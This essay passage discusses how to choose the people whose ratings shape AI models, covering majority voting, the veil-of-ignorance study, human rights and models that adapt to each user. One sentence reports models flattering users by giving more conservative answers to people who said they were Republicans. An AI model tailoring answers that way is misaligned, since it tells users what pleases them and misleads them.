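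Condorcet's jury theorem gives a mathematical argument for trusting majorities, but only under certain conditions. If people judge independently, a large crowd is almost always right when each person is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and almost always wrong when each is slightly more likely to be wrong. The earlier table of majority labels rests on the same arithmetic. Schuster and Kilov point out that a whole society can share a moral mistake. They imagine one that glorifies youth and so wrongly approves of putting old people at risk to protect the young. Their example is relevant to real rater pools, which have often included very few people over 65.

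One possible remedy is to change what raters know when they choose. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing your place in society or your own moral beliefs. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested a simpler version that hid people's position in a game, in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who did not know their position more often chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first, and more often stood by that choice on reflection. The researchers attribute this to greater concern for fairness, rather than to political views or attitudes to risk. The method could help a pool choose general rules, such as whether to use worst-group training. It is less useful for comparing answers about abortion or God, because raters still know their own religion.

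Human rights can't replace public judgment entirely, because people disagree about what those rights include. Gabriel notes that rights against harm, such as freedom from violence, have wide support but leave many questions open. Rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, and it isn't obvious how they apply to a chatbot.

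A reasonable approach is to let the majority of raters decide matters such as tone and length, while protecting a short list of rights that ratings cannot override. For borderline cases of harm, the pool needs enough members of the group at risk, and the developer needs to look at their ratings separately before averaging them with everyone else's.

### What if models adapt to their users?

Developers may not need to choose a single population. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and can split up rather than make the minority eat somewhere they hate. Developers could likewise build a separate model for each country, or collect ratings first and then group people with similar preferences. A single model could also adapt to each user.

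This would work well for many matters of taste. If one person likes blunt answers and another likes gentle ones, neither loses anything when the other gets the answers they prefer. But Conitzer and colleagues also warn that separate models may divide people unnecessarily and conflict with one another. Some institutions, such as a national government that has to treat all its citizens alike, need a single system. Adapting to users can also turn into flattery, as when models gave more conservative answers to people who said they were Republicans.

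Even adaptable models need shared limits. Gabriel and Keeling quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wants "broad bounds set by society that are hard to break, and then user choice". This resembles John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to do as they wish unless they harm others. It makes the choice of population less important for everyday answers, but the same choice comes back when someone has to set the bounds. At least four things would still need a common decision:

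- What counts as harm to other people. Raters from different groups already disagree about which answers are unsafe.
- Which facts stay the same for everyone. A model that told one community a vaccine was safe and another that it was dangerous would be misleading at least one of them.
- How the model should behave before it knows anything about the user. Many people never change a default setting.
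- Who speaks for a community, and what a member who disagrees with it can ask for.

Adapting an assistant to a community is especially hard when the community's members disagree. Suppose a religious family sets its shared assistant never to mention assisted dying, and the dying mother asks it what her legal options are. Following the family's preference would mean withholding information from one of its members. Any rule that guarantees her an answer has to come from outside the family, and the developer still has to decide whose views should shape that rule.
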